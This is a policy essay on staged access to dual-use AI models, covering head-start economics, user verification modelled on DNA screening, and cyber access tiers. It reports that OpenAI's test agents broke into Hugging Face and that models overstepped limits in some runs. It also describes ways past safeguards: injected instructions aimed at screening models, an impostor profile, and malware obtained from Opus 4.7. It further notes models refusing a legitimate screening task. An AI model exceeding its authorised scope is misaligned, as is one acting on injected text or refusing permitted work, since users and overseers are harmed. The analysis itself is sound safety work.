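Economists have begun to model when such a head start is worthwhile. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has the AI model to itself and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for. The results apply when the bank starts with few exposed flaws.

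The head start gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and liability gives it a reason to use that time. Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will hurry, so the bank may spend more on extra defence than that defence saves. A longer head start weakens this effect, because the attacker cannot respond until it has access to the model. If the head start is long enough, full liability is best. But a longer head start also makes everyone else wait to use the model, which can favour a shorter one with partial liability.

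Depending on these quantities, the best policy may be to withhold the model, stage it or release it at once. A simpler calculation, which leaves out liability and the attacker's choices, shows why all three can occur:

net value of release = V − c × w − H × e^(−r × w)

V is the value of releasing the model immediately if nobody misused it, c is the value lost with each month of delay, and w is the length of the head start in months. H is the expected harm with no head start, and r is the monthly rate at which defenders remove flaws. If rH is no greater than c, waiting is not worthwhile, so the owner should release the model at once if V exceeds H and withhold it otherwise. If rH is greater than c, the best head start is w = ln(rH/c)/r months.

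Suppose H is 100, c is 5 and r is 0.3. The best head start is then six months, which causes a loss of 30 from delay and leaves an expected harm of 17. Staging is worthwhile if V is more than 47, and below that the owner should withhold. If c were 30 or more, the loss from delay would outweigh the benefit of any head start.

Now suppose that better AI doubles the speed of repair. The best head start shortens to about four months, and staging beats withholding whenever V is more than 29. Gans reaches a similar conclusion in his fuller model, where the attacker's search also improves. Better search makes staging the right choice in more circumstances, but does not necessarily lengthen the best head start. He also finds that the case for a short head start and weak liability is stronger when broad access is more valuable.

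Real banks have used early access much as Gans's bank does. Goldman Sachs's chief executive said in April that the bank had Mythos and was using it defensively, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. But Gans's model has only one bank, so it includes no banks without access. Michelle Bowman, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said banks of all sizes had told the Fed they were concerned about access to Mythos, according to GARP, a risk managers' association. Early access for the largest banks does little for a small bank that runs different software.

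Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue more definitely for giving defenders early access. In their model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, whereas a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides receive the same AI model on the same day, both work faster, but the attacker's process is still shorter. Withholding the AI model helps neither side, because both keep using the older one. Only early release to defenders gives them an advantage, and this was the best policy across the range of capabilities that Landolt and colleagues considered. Those capabilities were estimated by a panel of language models, so the direction of the result deserves more confidence than its size.

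An owner can also use a trial period to learn how dangerous a model is. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, and decide after the trial whether to release or withdraw the model. Withdrawal is possible only if the owner can end access, so a trial should use hosting, not downloads.

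### How long a restriction helps

Restricting a model delays access to its sensitive capabilities only until people can get them elsewhere. One way to estimate that delay is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

In July, AISI found that open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

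Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. If an open-weight model takes the average four to seven months to catch up, it might match Mythos Preview's abilities between August and November. But the lag for a single model could differ from the past average for several reasons.

AISI counted Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the biggest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and warned that its measurements did not predict when open-weight models would match them. Open-weight models have taken very different amounts of time to match past jumps. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on the WeirdML coding benchmark, found that they took more than a year to match GPT-4. But the first capable open reasoning model came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. If Mythos Preview took as long to match as GPT-4 did, open-weight models would not match it until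 after April 2027.

Analysts usually calculate an open-weight model's lag from the date a closed model first did as well. This can also mislead, because it does not show how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a general index because it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

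Evaluations of the newest open-weight models suggest that August was too early. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

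On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. That dates its level to between mid-March and mid-April, or earlier if the lag is counted from the model's release. The best open-weight model had therefore probably reached the level of the models that came just before Mythos Preview. An open-weight model could still match Mythos Preview in November, but it might not do so until well into 2027. The estimate doesn't cover biology, where data is scarcer and AISI did no comparable tests.

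Defenders should plan for the short end of the range, since being ready too late hurts them much more than being ready too early. People who report a software flaw customarily give its maker 90 days to fix it before publishing, so four to seven months allows for one or two rounds of repair. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. But a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A head start therefore has to be long enough for the repairs to reach users' computers.

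Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes this condition precise. A head start works only if the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. If each of these random times has a constant rate, the probability is:

chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start. In Commey's baseline, capable attackers take 1.05 years on average. If defenders take three months on average, a three-month head start succeeds 57% of the time and a six-month one 74%. If attackers instead take four months on average, as the lag in open-weight models might suggest, the six-month head start succeeds only 55% of the time. Faster repair would then help more than a longer head start, which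 would hardly help because attackers usually obtain a substitute before the six months end.

### The case for openness

Scientists have good reason to want the weights. Carter and Butchello count reproducibility, peer review and further development among the legitimate reasons for access, and ask owners to accommodate them whenever possible. AISI adds that users of open-weight models can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (Attackers pay the low price too.)

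Controlled access also concentrates power in a few developers, who tend to choose other large companies as their first users. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run.

Supporters of openness also claim that it helps defenders directly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replied that this was overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics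 in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to keep up.

Well-funded attackers can often steal a model, distil it or buy access through a middleman, while small defenders have to wait. In the baseline of Commey's model, capable attackers obtain a substitute faster than ordinary defenders, who take 1.43 years on average. Immediate release would raise the chance that a defender has the ability after one year by 50 percentage points, and the chance that a capable attacker has it by only 39 points. If those were the only two groups, and the ability were equally useful to both, release would favour the defenders.

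Opportunists, however, have little chance of finding a substitute, so they gain almost the full benefit of release. Commey's comparison depends heavily on how much harm opportunists do, how much a unit of attacking ability outweighs a unit of defending ability, and how much harm comes from being unable to recall the weights. He finds that open release, controlled access and a head start for defenders are each best under some assumptions. For a model that helps novices make weapons, opportunists are the main worry and the harm could be irreversible, so the argument for open weights is weak. That argument is much stronger when equivalent weights are already public, because opportunists then gain little.

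A host can meet some of the demand for openness without publishing anything. It can charge small users less, admit many more defenders than Anthropic did in April, and keep old versions running so that others can repeat experiments. For the AAV model, it could also give the weights to a few hospitals that cannot send patient data outside. But users need their own copy of the weights to be protected if the host goes out of business or decides to compete with them.

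## Checking who the users are

An owner that restricts a model has to decide who can use it, both when the owner hosts the model and when it sends out the weights. The owner usually wants to know whether applicants are who they claim to be, whether they belong to a legitimate institution or group, and whether their project needs the model. These questions need separate checks, because someone with a valid passport may have no connection to biology, and a respected virologist may have no project that requires the model. OpenAI and Anthropic ask similar questions of people who want to use their most capable cybersecurity models.

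Carter and Butchello suggest evidence for answering each question in their framework for biological tools. A user who wants more sensitive access also has to pass the checks for less sensitive access.

| Access requested | Identity | Affiliation | Need for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1; level 2 by API | No check | No check | No check |
| Level 2 download; level 3 by API | Automated check of an email address or phone number | Institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation | No check |
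| Level 3 download; level 4 by API | Phone or video call, or government-issued identification | Publications, conferences, or an employer with a relevant mission | No direct check; a training module on misuse, if one exists |
| Level 4 download | As for level 3 download | Institutional support or oversight of the project | Project plans, funding documents, and a colleague who knows the plans |

An automated email check shows only that the applicant can read messages sent to the address they gave. Even so, a few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that basic checks on a hosted tool would help keep out bots, including language models.

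The suggested checks provide weaker evidence that users need the tool. Carter and Butchello describe the users who may download a level 3 tool as having "a reason to access the tool", but none of their checks requires users to give that reason. For example, a hospital researcher would not have to explain which treatment they need the gene-therapy model that designs AAV variants for. They could download it after a video call, with a list of publications and a completed training module. An owner could fix this by asking for a short description of the project.

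The checks are also still a proposal. A month after publishing the framework, NTI was planning to define the risk tiers more clearly and build a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### What DNA suppliers check

Carter and Butchello modelled their checks on those of companies that make DNA to order. A laboratory sends the company a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post. Most orders are harmless, but Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* that a buyer can use synthetic DNA to create a pathogen without a live sample of it. Suppliers therefore compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and call a worrying match a "sequence of concern".

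*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) describes customer checks at three stages. The supplier verifies identity and basic legitimacy when a customer opens an account, and looks at shipping and payment details when the customer places an order. If it flags a sequence, it investigates the user and the intended use.

*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance issued in 2024 by the US and UK governments, an industry consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity, and should also verify legitimacy and intended use when an order contains a sequence of concern. For these orders, the UK and industry guidance include a check of government-issued identification, which the other two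 do not mention.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, has turned this guidance into forms that suppliers can use:

- For an ordinary order, a new customer gives a name, contact details, shipping address and affiliation. The supplier checks the name against government watchlists, confirms that the email address works and matches the institution, and looks up the shipping address on a map.
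- For a sequence of concern, the supplier verifies identity through a call, a commercial identity service or official documents. The customer also provides evidence such as publications, grants or permits, describes the intended use, and asks a biosafety officer to sign the form.

Customers often describe their intended use only as "research purposes". Even a detailed description can be hard to judge, since an expert in one pathogen may know little about another. IBBIS therefore gives more weight to the biosafety officer's signature. If the institution has reviewed and approved the work, the supplier does not need to assess it independently.

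In November 2026, the US government tied such checks to research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA) and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers.

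### Where the comparison with DNA fails

A DNA supplier sees what a customer wants with each order, and the host of a model likewise sees each request. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use the model without making further requests, so a single check at the time of download has to cover everything the recipient might later do.

It is also easier to recognise a known pathogen's DNA than to tell what a new design would do. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that nobody can yet predict biological function reliably, so keyword filters and output screening are poorly suited to biological tools. They would rather have owners verify and monitor users. Their argument is strongest for very novel designs. For more recognisable requests, a host can do as DNA suppliers do and ask for stronger credentials only when a request falls into a sensitive category.

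On the other hand, a model provides a design and not a physical product. Carter and Butchello therefore ask less of users than DNA suppliers do. For high-risk orders, suppliers often want institutional documents and a biosafety officer's signed approval, which goes beyond the checks for a level 4 download. (A tool connected to laboratory robots would need more oversight.)

This leniency makes sense if a DNA supplier is likely to catch a dangerous design later, but experts cited in *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group ARI, estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new US policy, describes another gap seen by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which is that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them together.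 A model's owner should therefore not assume that DNA suppliers will stop what its own checks miss.

### How many mistakes to expect

Malicious applicants are probably rare, so most of the people that even an accurate check rejects will be honest. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 10 are malicious, and the check rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the honest ones. It would reject about 2,000 honest people and 9 or 10 malicious ones. These figures are invented, but a real check would probably do worse.

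The owner refuses about 2,000 honest people and, on average, 9.5 malicious ones. Only about one in 210 of those refused is malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence against anyone. On average, 0.5 malicious users get in. If the check's mistakes are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets in.

Now suppose that everyone the owner refuses appeals to a human reviewer, who reinstates 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. Alternatively, the owner could require everyone to pass a second, independent check with the same error rates as the first. It could also check only the people who want sensitive functions. If there are 5,000 of them, including all 10 malicious applicants, the results are:

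| Procedure | Honest applicants refused | Malicious applicants admitted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One check for everyone | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| One check, then an appeal | 200 | 1.45 |
| Two checks, both of which applicants must pass | 3,960 | 0.025 |
| One check, only for sensitive functions | 100 | 0.5 |

The appeal lets in 1,800 more honest people but nearly triples the number of malicious users, because it gives almost all malicious applicants another chance. To keep the average below one, the reviewer would have to reinstate no more than about 5% of the malicious applicants. An appeal should therefore include new evidence, such as a call to the applicant's department on a number the reviewer looked up independently.

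A second check adds security only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Someone who has stolen a professor's email account will pass every check that relies on that account. If the model's owner has correctly identified which functions are sensitive, checking only the users of those functions avoids most wrongful refusals without reducing security. DNA suppliers similarly reserve their strictest checks for sequences of concern.

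Real error rates are hard to find. Acelas and colleagues gave two experts and five language models the profiles of 41 real researchers, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The screeners had to verify details such as the researcher's affiliation and email domain, and check sanctions lists. The experts were right 89.0% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to publication and sanctions databases, was right 90.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable. The study measured how well screeners read public records about people who are not trying to deceive them, so it provides little evidence of how often they would catch someone who lied.

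### Ways past the checks

Acelas and colleagues tested one deceptive profile, in which the applicant claimed to work for "PathoSense Labs", an invented company with nearly the same web address as a real Belgian biotechnology firm. All ten set-ups (five models, each with and without the extra databases) flagged most of the warning signs in the profile, but eight accepted the company as real. Most of those eight found accurate information about the real firm and treated it as evidence that the fake one was legitimate. This is a single case, but it shows how a search for supporting evidence can help an impostor. Applicants might also hide instructions to the screening model in a web page or document, a risk that human screeners do not face.

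Stealing or borrowing a real account is easier than inventing a company. Borrowing is hard to spot because sharing is common in laboratories. One person often orders DNA for a whole research group, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026). If a laboratory used a model the same way, the model's owner would give the whole group access after checking only one member. Individual accounts with a second login factor, such as a physical key, would make theft harder, but a user could still lend a colleague the password and key.

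None of these checks measures intent, so they offer little protection against an insider with real credentials. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, but somebody in his position would have had the identity documents, the publications and quite possibly the project to pass every check in NTI's framework. Insiders can also cause harm without meaning to. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* warns of legitimate researchers who evade the rules on transporting biological material because the official process is slow. A researcher might share model weights for the same reason. An owner has to guard against insiders by monitoring use and limiting what any one user can do.

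A check that was correct when it was done can also be out of date a year later. When Acelas and colleagues reviewed 126 screening errors, about a quarter came from failing to find information that other screeners had found, such as a researcher's move to another institution. Old publications add to the problem because they still list the previous employer. An owner can set an expiry date for each approval and ask the institution to confirm the user's affiliation before renewing the approval. With annual renewal, a former employee could still have access for up to a year unless the institution reports departures.

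### When the customer is not the user

Resellers also create a problem because the supplier may know the customer but not the person who will use the product. In 2010, US government guidance separated the "customer" from the "principal user" after suppliers and buyers pointed out that they were not always the same. HHS, the US health department, now recommends that everyone who passes on a sequence of concern verify the next recipient and keep a record of the transfer.

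Carter and colleagues consider the handling of resellers the least developed part of customer screening. Some resellers take orders in one country and pass them to a manufacturer in another, and the manufacturer has little contact with the final user. The IBBIS forms include a promise for resellers to make that they will screen their own customers, but the forms work only if a reseller discloses that it is one.

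A company might build a website on top of a hosted model's API and sell access to its own customers. The model's owner would then see thousands of requests from one approved account, and could not tell whether a strange series of requests came from one person or fifty. The owner could require the company to verify its users and attach a separate code to each user's requests. This would let the owner trace a pattern without learning everyone's name, although a dishonest company could still give one user several codes. Refusing all resellers would be safer, but it would harm researchers who depend on a local company to handle payment and support.

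### Who the checks exclude

Affiliation and publications are convenient evidence because a screener can find them online, but they favour people at established institutions. Independent researchers may have neither. Students and laboratory technicians often have an affiliation but no publications.

Even requiring an institutional email address can exclude legitimate researchers. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, including some at well-established universities, often use personal addresses. Eight of the 41 researchers in Acelas and colleagues' main sample had no institutional address, though the share among real applicants may differ because the team chose the sample partly for geographic variety.

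Acelas and colleagues treated a personal address as a warning sign in their scoring rules, and counted it as an error when the language models failed to flag one, as they often did for reputable researchers in China. A screener that followed the rule perfectly would have scored better and flagged more honest people. Whether that is an improvement depends on what follows a flag, because a phone call takes the applicant a few minutes, while an automatic refusal may end their project.

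Requiring a biosafety officer's signature causes similar trouble. An early IBBIS draft asked for one from every established institution. Reviewers objected that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. Watchlists create false matches between people with the same name, especially when the name comes from a non-Latin script. (Sanctions and export rules can also exclude people because of their nationality or institution, however good their other evidence is.)

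An average error rate can hide all this. In the invented example, the check refused 2% of honest applicants. Suppose 90% of those applicants come from well-documented institutions, and the check wrongly refuses 1% of them and 11% of the rest. The overall rate is still 2%, but the less documented tenth would account for 1,100 of the 2,000 wrongful refusals.

### Remedies and what they cost

Carter and colleagues recommend setting fixed requirements for what a supplier must verify but accepting different kinds of evidence. The current IBBIS form does this. If an applicant has no biosafety officer to sign, the supplier can look for two other signs that the institution is legitimate, such as legal registration and a life-sciences mission. Carter and colleagues admit that collecting such varied evidence is laborious. Accepting more kinds of evidence also gives an impostor more choice of which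 documents to forge.

Much of the cost of checking users is staff time. Acelas and colleagues estimate that a manual check costs $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted one $1.18, including a human's review of the model's report. Checking 100,000 applicants would therefore cost about $1.4 million manually or $118,000 with AI assistance. Manually reviewing only the 2,000 or so people refused would cost about $28,000. These estimates leave out correspondence with applicants, which poorly documented people need most. Acelas and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of £73 for checking the customer behind a flagged DNA order. They had to exclude several models, including GPT-5, that often refused the screening task as a biosecurity risk.

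Research institutions could do some of the checking. In the first tier of Feldman and colleagues' proposed scheme, they vouch for their own members. A university knows its staff far better than a model's owner does, and can report when somebody leaves. The new US policy on DNA gives institutions a reason to be careful, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. It could also make them reluctant to vouch for visitors and junior staff. Independent researchers would need another sponsor, such as a funder or a professional society.

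Another option is a credential that many suppliers and model owners accept, so that applicants prove their identity only once. Carter and colleagues suggest building on ORCID, the identification numbers that many scientists already use to list their publications. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) reports that US officials debated lists of pre-approved customers, including their risks and burdens. A shared credential would help people who struggle with each new form, but a thief could use a stolen one wherever it was accepted, and a mistaken refusal would affect an honest applicant in all of those places.

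Small developers may not be able to run any of these systems for long, especially if their staff change often. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that host many tools and apply the same criteria to everyone. Their interviewees warned that such platforms would be expensive, and that foreign users might distrust one run by the US government. Some scientists may also be unwilling to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

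Whichever system an owner chooses, the owner needs to count wrongful refusals as well as wrongful admissions. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for DNA suppliers by 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. For legitimate customers, it asks only that access remain "low-cost and low-friction", which is harder to measure. A model's owner could record refusals and successful appeals by country and type of institution. If most appeals from one group succeed, the owner is probably asking that group for the wrong evidence.

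## Running access tiers for cybersecurity work

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give verified security professionals more help than ordinary customers get. Each company sorts approved users into access tiers, and users in the same tier have passed the same checks and receive the same permissions. Lower tiers cover defensive work, such as analysing malicious software (malware). Higher tiers cover penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. Both programmes changed a lot during 2026, partly because the models improved and partly because the first rules hindered defenders.

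### How the programmes grew

OpenAI moved first, announcing a pilot on 5 February 2026 for defenders who wanted to use its new model GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse security work less often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that this model could also examine compiled software (programs in the form that computers run) without the source code that people write. Malware usually comes in compiled form.

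In May, OpenAI gave a smaller group of users a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and red teaming (imitating a real attacker). Many defenders still complained that models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That August, OpenAI split its programme into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with adjusted safeguards. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which they may use to research flaws and test exploits (working attacks that use a flaw).

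The newest of these models is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released on 5 November and rated Critical. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that only selected Red customers received it at first, with the rest to follow over several weeks.

Anthropic began with a much shorter list when it launched *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, giving Claude Mythos Preview to eleven large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it could not release such a model generally until it had safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these first on a less capable model.

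The project grew by about 150 organisations in June. Separately, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The rules in the table come mostly from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in early December. In these rules, multi-factor authentication means requiring a second proof of identity besides a password. It is phishing-resistant if a fake website cannot capture and reuse that proof, as with a physical security key. An API key is a long password that lets a program use the model.

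| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Penetration-testing firms and in-house red teams; no individuals | Organisations with authority to test critical systems such as power grids; no individuals |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, attack tools, exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
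| What stays blocked | Offensive work that needs a higher tier | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems, other acts that could cause physical harm or wide disruption | Fewest blocks, but the general prohibitions still apply |
| Security users must adopt | Multi-factor authentication and weekly replacement of API keys; from 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant logins and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant logins, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The Red Team measures, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
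| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent.

Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for different evidence than a biological tool's owner could, because security testers leave a public record of their work. A testing firm can qualify with one proof in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and supplies a redacted report or a client reference. This flexibility should help new firms,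 but a record of finding flaws shows skill more than honesty. A patient attacker could earn a CVE credit by reporting one flaw and keeping others secret.

Anthropic relies on applicants to attest to some security measures, such as running background checks, and enforces others technically. On its developer platform, a workspace cannot use the programme until its API key settings meet the rules, and Red Team users must turn API keys off altogether. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

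Anthropic reviews every Specialized applicant with the US government. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, since most operators need help with defence and can get it in the lowest tier. Anthropic may also turn away an applicant whose identity and need for the model are genuine. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers whether somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

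A rejected applicant may try again after seven days. This helps honest people who sent the wrong documents, but it also gives impostors more chances. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of fooling the reviewers, an impostor who tried five times would have a 23% chance of getting through at least once. Reviewers can reduce that risk by comparing each new application with the old ones.

### Serving other companies' customers

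Many organisations buy their security from outside firms, so a programme limited to in-house teams would exclude them. But letting a security firm pass on its access to customers the developer has not checked would be risky.

Anthropic separates an approved organisation's customers from the model. Approval normally covers only the organisation's own systems, and the organisation must apply again for each service it sells. In a "managed service", the organisation's staff operate the model and give the customer a finished report. By December, Anthropic was also considering defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but it was not yet accepting products that let customers write their own prompts.

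OpenAI opened this route earlier with its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets participating security vendors use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, June 2026).

Not letting customers prompt the model themselves prevents the most direct misuse and makes the vendor responsible for everything the model does. But a finished report can still list serious flaws, so the vendor has to make sure the customer owns the system the report covers.

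### What changes when a user gains permission

The simplest way to give a verified user more help is to relax the classifiers, the separate programs that block forbidden requests and answers. SecurityWeek described how this worked for Claude Opus 5. Ordinary users could search source code for flaws, but the classifiers blocked penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Members of the Cyber Verification Program got a version with looser restrictions.

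Classifiers suit a tiered programme because the developer can set them differently for each account and tighten them again within minutes. They don't change the underlying model, which may have been trained to refuse the same requests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol can still refuse some highly dual-use requests from Daybreak Blue users.

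OpenAI trains separate cybersecurity models that refuse less. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber carried out 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of authorised red-teaming requests. The training also improves the model's skill. On ExploitGym, OpenAI's test of exploiting specified flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

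A model that refuses fewer requests needs tighter control. It will rarely refuse anyone who gets into an approved account, so classifiers and monitoring have to catch any misuse.

A 2025 proposal would build permissions into the model. A developer would train separate "expert modules" to hold sensitive knowledge, and the system would switch on a module only for users with the right credentials. A clever prompt could not extract knowledge from a module that was switched off. But the developer has to be able to separate the sensitive knowledge from everything else. That looks difficult in cybersecurity, since Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and removing those skills would make the model bad at ordinary programming. It may be easier in biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge concerns particular pathogens. Modules would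 also not protect against someone who stole the complete set of weights.

Permission to attack one system doesn't extend to neighbouring systems, and an AI agent can exceed its permission even if its user is honest. OpenAI's agents did this in July when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. International Business Times Australia reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber, when given no special safety instructions, overstepped its limits in 5.51% of test runs, and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%.

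This is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it itself, and GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the July incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A model may behave better in situations like those it trained on than in new ones. Even seven violations could be serious if one affected a hospital.

### Anthropic's test of its tiers

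Anthropic tested how much each tier allows with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges, with five attempts at each, using the safeguard settings for different users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results.

| Access | Attempts that safeguards blocked | Successful attempts |
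|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the success rate was 67.6%, almost the same as the Red Team tier's 68%. (No whole number of successes in 50 attempts gives 67.6%, so Anthropic must have calculated that rate differently or from other runs.) So for this kind of attack, wrongly admitting somebody to the Red Team tier does about as much damage as removing the safeguards, while wrongly admitting them to the Defense tier does much less. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to demand strong evidence from Red Team applicants and aim to answer Defense applicants within two days.

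The Defense tier's safeguards failed to block four attempts (8%), and all four succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 57% chance of at least one success. But the attempts were not fully independent, because the benchmark has only ten challenges. The four successes could all have come from one challenge that the classifiers misjudged, in which case an attacker with a different goal would gain nothing from trying again. An attacker who repeatedly set off the classifiers would also risk losing the account.

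Anthropic designed the tiers, set the safeguards and ran the test, so the results would be more convincing if an outside group repeated it. The published counts also don't show how well the tiers work against someone who disguises an attack as defensive work or splits it into innocent-looking pieces. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a practitioner, describes his experience with the earlier, single-level programme. He found the verification light and, once approved, could still get Opus 4.7 to produce plainly malicious software. That programme had no separate tier for offensive work, so his experience supports creating one more than it counts against the current tiers.

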